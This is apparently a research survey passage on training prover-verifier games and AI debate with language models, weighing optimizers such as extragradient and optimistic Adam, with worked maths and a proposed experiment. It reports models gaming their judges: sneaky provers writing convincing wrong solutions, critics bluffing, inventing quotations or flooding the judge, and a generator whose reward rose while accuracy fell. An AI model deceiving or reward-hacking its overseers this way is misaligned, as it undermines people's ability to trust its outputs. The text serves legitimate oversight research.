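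Researchers who moved to language models mostly trained in rounds. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to grade-school maths problems. They then froze it and trained a larger prover against it with PPO, the policy gradient method that also did well in games with hidden information. The prover earned reward for correct, convincing solutions in its helpful role and for incorrect, convincing ones in its sneaky role. In each round, they restarted both models from their original weights and changed only the verifier's training data, adding solutions from earlier provers.

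Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, compared several protocols in which a verifier questions a prover over several turns. They tested these on two tasks, recognising when two graphs have the same structure and finding bugs in code. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used different prompts to train one network as both a generator that solved maths problems and a critic that argued against its solutions. A weaker language model judged them.

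| Study | Training method | Order of play | Trouble reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | Adam | Alternating, with one or five verifier steps per prover step | Fluctuating verifier |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Supervised verifier, PPO prover | Rounds, with restarts | Unstable with a very small verifier |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Direct preference optimization | Two rounds of self-play, fixed judge | None prominent |
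| Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs | Independent PPO | Together | Most protocols did not improve |
| Hammond and Adam-Day, code | Fine-tuning on successful transcripts | Eight rounds, with restarts | Verifier rejected too often |
| Kenton and colleagues | Proprietary reinforcement learning | Together, fixed judge | Critic overwhelmed the judge |

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also keeps the rounds and the restarts. It trains translator models to rewrite a solver's answers so that a verifier can check them, alternating between training the translators and training the verifier. Other researchers remove the game by fixing one player. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains a verifier for a fixed generator, and reports that Amit and colleagues train a prover against a fixed verifier already known to be sound.

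Within a round, one player learns against a frozen opponent, so there is no rotation for a look-ahead step to correct. The players can still circle from one round to the next. Suppose two players of matching pennies take turns choosing the best reply to the other's latest choice. The player who wants a match copies the opponent's heads, the opponent switches to tails, the first player follows, and the opponent returns to heads, so the cycle repeats forever.

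Keeping old data weakens such cycles. Kirchner and colleagues mixed solutions from all earlier provers, while Arnesen and colleagues and Hammond and Adam-Day added each round's transcripts to a growing collection. This resembles fictitious play, in which each player replies to the average of the opponent's past choices. In zero-sum games, the players' average choices then approach an equilibrium. Like the classical guarantee for gradient steps, this result applies to the average, not the latest choice, but a developer would normally deploy the latest verifier.

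An optimistic or extragradient update therefore matters most when both players keep their weights and learn together. Among the language-model studies, only the one by Kenton and colleagues and the similar work it discusses meet both conditions.

### Failures without circling

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable. To look for cycles, they matched each generator checkpoint against critics from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later. Early in training, later versions of each player did better against the same opponent. This pattern faded after about 40% of the run, and they saw no clear cycling.

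The xy game shows why their check is informative. A player on a circular orbit always does at least as well against the opponent's current position by moving to its slightly later position, so circling would have looked like endless progress. However, the check would miss a cycle lasting about 5% of the run, because the players would be back where they started. It also covers only one setting of the game.

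The more serious problem was the judge. Without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

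Hammond and Adam-Day traced their main failure to training only on transcripts in which the verifier had judged correctly. Their verifier began by rejecting most code, so the training data contained few examples of correct acceptance, and the verifier learned to reject even more. They greatly reduced the problem by replacing the verifier's verdict with the true label in 80% of transcripts at first and lowering that share to zero by the end. They also describe two optimizers that account for how the opponent will respond, but did not use them in their experiments.

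Kirchner and colleagues found that the two roles of their prover could develop different writing styles, which let the verifier score well by recognising the style instead of checking the mathematics. This separation persisted under one reward function but faded in later rounds under another. Training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. In these cases the remedy was to change the reward, the data or the rules.

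### Messages that gradients cannot cross

A GAN's discriminator tells the generator, through its gradient, how to change every pixel. A language model produces text by choosing one token at a time, and gradients cannot pass through those choices. The prover learns only a reward R for the whole message, and reinforcement learning estimates its gradient from samples:

$$g=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\,|\,x)$$

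where π_θ(z|x) is the probability that the prover writes message z. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

For example, suppose both players in matching pennies choose heads 60% of the time, and each adjusts its log-odds of choosing heads. The exact gradient is about 0.1, while the estimate from a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging over 25 games reduces the noise to about the size of the gradient. If a look-ahead step changes the gradient by a tenth, or 0.01, reducing the noise in one update to the size of that change takes about 2,500 games.

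Noise also limits how close the players can get to equilibrium. In the xy game, add independent noise with standard deviation s to every gradient. The average squared distance of the extragradient method from equilibrium then settles at

$$\frac{2s^2(1+\eta^2)}{1-\eta^2}$$

which is close to 2s² for every small step size η. Smaller steps reduce the effect of the noise, but they weaken the inward pull by just as much.

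A penalty for moving away from a fixed point behaves differently. If it adds $\tfrac{c}{2}$ times the squared distance from zero to each player's loss, plain simultaneous steps settle at

$$\frac{2s^2\eta}{2c-\eta(1+c^2)}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. These are the typical distances when s = 0.1 and c = 0.1:

| Method | η = 0.1 | η = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extragradient, no penalty | 0.143 | 0.142 |
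| Plain simultaneous steps with the penalty | 0.142 | 0.053 |

Cutting the learning rate to a quarter brings the players much closer when there is a penalty, but does almost nothing for the extragradient method without one. The penalty makes the difference, since an extragradient method with the same penalty would benefit too.

Arnesen et al. and Kirchner et al. both used a penalty of this kind, for drifting from the starting model. GANs have no natural equivalent because an untrained generator produces only noise. However, the calculation overstates the penalty's benefit by centring it on the equilibrium. The starting model is usually not at the equilibrium, so a strong penalty shifts the point where training settles.

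### Judges, scores and checkpoints

A GAN's discriminator always adapts, but many debate systems freeze the judge. This removes one source of rotation and leaves only the interaction between the debaters, which can be weak. In experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but the debaters' replies to each other seemed to matter little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when the two sides argued without seeing each other's speeches. If each debater's success depends mainly on the quality of its own speeches, its best strategy hardly depends on its opponent's, and there is little rotation for an optimizer to remove.

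Freezing the judge creates the opposite danger, because the other models can learn its weaknesses and it cannot adapt. When Kenton and colleagues trained a generator without a critic, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic helped if the critic was also trained, but in preliminary tests, frozen critics did no better than no critic.

FID has no direct counterpart in these games. A debater's win rate against a copy of itself is weak evidence of progress, since both copies can improve or deteriorate together. Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy on problems with known answers, which is closer to what they want to measure than an image score is, but supervision is most needed on problems whose answers nobody knows.

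This makes the end of a training run matter more than it does in a GAN. Brock and colleagues could let BigGAN collapse and use a checkpoint saved shortly before. Kenton and colleagues point out that, without true answers, developers cannot tell when a judge has begun to fail or which checkpoint was best. Their generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it trained directly on the correct answers. They cared more that accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak.

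### The cost of a trial step

Counting gradient evaluations works reasonably well as a measure of compute for GANs, because the generator produces a batch of images in one pass. In debate, the models write their arguments one token at a time, and the judge must then read them. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight verdicts on each exchange.

Suppose one update of a prover and a small verifier takes 100 seconds: 80 for generating and scoring transcripts, 18 for the prover's gradient and 2 for the verifier's. An extragradient step needs gradients at the trial weights, so the players must generate a second set of transcripts with those weights.

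| Method | Gradient evaluations | Seconds per prover update |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, one verifier step | 2 | 100 |
| Adam, five verifier steps on the same transcripts | 6 | 108 |
| Optimistic Adam | 2 | 100 |
| Extra-Adam, new transcripts at the trial point | 4 | 200 |
| Lookahead with Adam | 2 | 100 |

Extra-Adam computes a third fewer gradients per update than Adam with five verifier steps, but it takes 85% longer because its trial step needs new transcripts, while Adam's additional verifier steps can reuse them. Extra-Adam therefore loses the compute advantage it has in GANs over training the discriminator for many steps per update. In the 200 seconds that one extra-Adam update takes, Adam could make two updates, or make one with twice as many transcripts and halve the variance of the prover's gradient.

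Reusing the old transcripts at the trial point would cut the time to 120 seconds, but it would miss the effect of the opponent's trial move, which reaches the prover's gradient only through new replies and verdicts. One could reweight each transcript by the ratio of its probability under the trial weights to its original probability, but these ratios vary a great deal for long texts. If the probability of each token changes at random by about 2%, the probability of a 1,000-token transcript typically changes by a factor of nearly two.

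A trial step that required fresh data would double the number of speeches and verdicts needed for debate training. In the two training rounds run by Arnesen and colleagues, one debater wrote two versions of its speech at each turn so that they could be compared. Each debate took nine speeches and four verdicts to produce three comparisons. Each round needed 7,512 comparisons, or about 22,500 speeches and 10,000 verdicts.

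Optimistic Adam avoids the second set of transcripts, but it has a problem with PPO, which usually takes several gradient steps on each set. The opponent's text does not change between those steps, so the difference between consecutive gradients reflects batch noise and the player's own updates. An optimistic step would extrapolate from that difference as if it predicted the opponent's next update. A sensible version would compare gradients only between successive sets of transcripts.

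### Whether a new optimizer could secure convergence

The record gives little reason to expect that changing the optimizer alone would make these games converge. In GANs, every clear win that needed no more gradient computation than Adam came from a single experiment. Text games add noise, make extragradient steps require more computation, and often include a penalty that already damps rotation. The failures researchers have encountered came from exploitable judges and misleading training data, and a look-ahead step addresses neither problem.

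The reason to try such an optimizer anyway is that supervision requires a verifier that is reliable against provers it did not train with. GAN users, by contrast, need only the generator's samples, which can be excellent at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, in their basic protocol, the players form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium of a particular kind. A valid system can still make errors, but it limits how often any prover can succeed with a false claim. A verifier away from that equilibrium might still score well against the prover it trained with, but that score would not show how well a better prover would do against it.

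Poor results on images are therefore weaker evidence against using these optimizers to train debaters and provers. A method that improved only the final weights would have helped GAN builders little, because they could choose a checkpoint by its FID, but it could be quite useful to someone who cannot identify the best checkpoint.

### Equilibria that are not honest

An optimizer that reliably finds Nash equilibria could still fail to produce honest players, because a game can have equilibria in which nobody is honest. Suppose the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends the same message whatever the truth. This is a Nash equilibrium because the prover gains nothing by sending informative messages that the verifier ignores, and the verifier gains nothing by using messages that contain no information. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

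The order of play affects which equilibria exist. Anil and colleagues examined eight arrangements, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. Only two guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound. In both, the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem, and the prover then replies. The equilibria of such games are called Stackelberg equilibria, in which the leader takes the follower's best reply into account. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending uninformative messages. The verifier can then only guess, and with equal numbers of true and false claims it accepts half the false ones.

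Optimistic and extragradient steps estimate where the opponent will be after its next move, but not how that move depends on the player's own choice, so they do not make the verifier a leader. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a method that includes this dependence by adding a term to the verifier's gradient for the prover's reaction and updating the prover faster. Computing the term exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every prover weight, which is impractical for large models. LOLA, an approximation that needs less computation, may fail to converge.

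Restarting the prover and training it fully against each new verifier is a cruder way to measure how the prover reacts. Kirchner and colleagues did this in a procedure designed around a game in which the verifier leads, and their verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds. If training in rounds already comes closer to the right kind of equilibrium, replacing it with a continuous extragradient method could make the results worse.

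A fixed judge can also make dishonesty the best strategy. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. Even with the stronger judge, instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it earned more reward by attacking them. A better optimizer would only have led the critic to such a strategy sooner. Changing the rules helped more, as the weakened judge became more reliable when the generator had a further turn to reply to the critic.

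### An experiment on optimizers

An experiment could separate these questions by comparing five optimizers on the same game: Adam with every setting tuned, Adam with beta1 at 0, optimistic Adam, extra-Adam, and Lookahead with Adam. Optimistic Adam and extra-Adam should also use a beta1 of 0, because both can spiral outward at 0.5. Both players should learn continuously, without restarts, because freezing one of them removes the motion that these methods are meant to correct.

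The plus-sign task of Anil and colleagues would be a good first stage. It runs on a single graphics card, and its gradients pass through the messages, so sampling adds little noise. A second stage would use a small language model on maths problems with known answers. If an optimistic or extragradient method helped in the first stage but not in the second, sampling noise would be the likely reason. Repeating the second stage with much larger batches would test that.

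Each optimizer should get the same total computing time, including time spent writing and judging transcripts, and the same number of trials to tune its learning rates and drift penalty. Extra-Adam would then make about half as many updates in the language-model stage. Adam should also be allowed larger batches, and every optimizer should be scored with and without an EMA of the model weights.

Four or five runs per optimizer would be too few. Suppose judge accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and a difference of three points would matter. Comparing four optimizers with tuned Adam, with an 80% chance of detecting each such difference and a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, takes about 23 runs per optimizer, including Adam, or 115 in all. That is feasible on the plus-sign task, but language models would probably have to be very small.

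The evaluation should use the final weights rather than the best checkpoint. The experimenters would freeze each finished verifier, train several new provers from scratch to make it accept false claims, and record the success rate of the strongest prover. They would also measure how often the verifier accepts correct solutions from a helpful prover, because a verifier that rejects everything would never accept a false claim. For debate, they would train new opponents against the finished debaters and record the opponents' win rate and the judge's accuracy.

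These attacks need to run for many steps. Kirchner and colleagues found that some verifiers withstood 8,000 steps of attack while smaller ones did not, and a short attack would have made both look equally safe. Anil and colleagues also searched directly for messages that would fool a frozen verifier, without training a prover. The plus-sign stage could repeat that test with little compute.

Matches between all pairs of checkpoints would show whether the players had been circling. If optimistic Adam reduced the circling and the verifier became harder for new provers to fool, the optimizer would have solved a real problem. If the circling stopped but new provers fooled the verifier just as often, the players would probably have settled on a bad equilibrium or stalled, and the next step would be to change the game.
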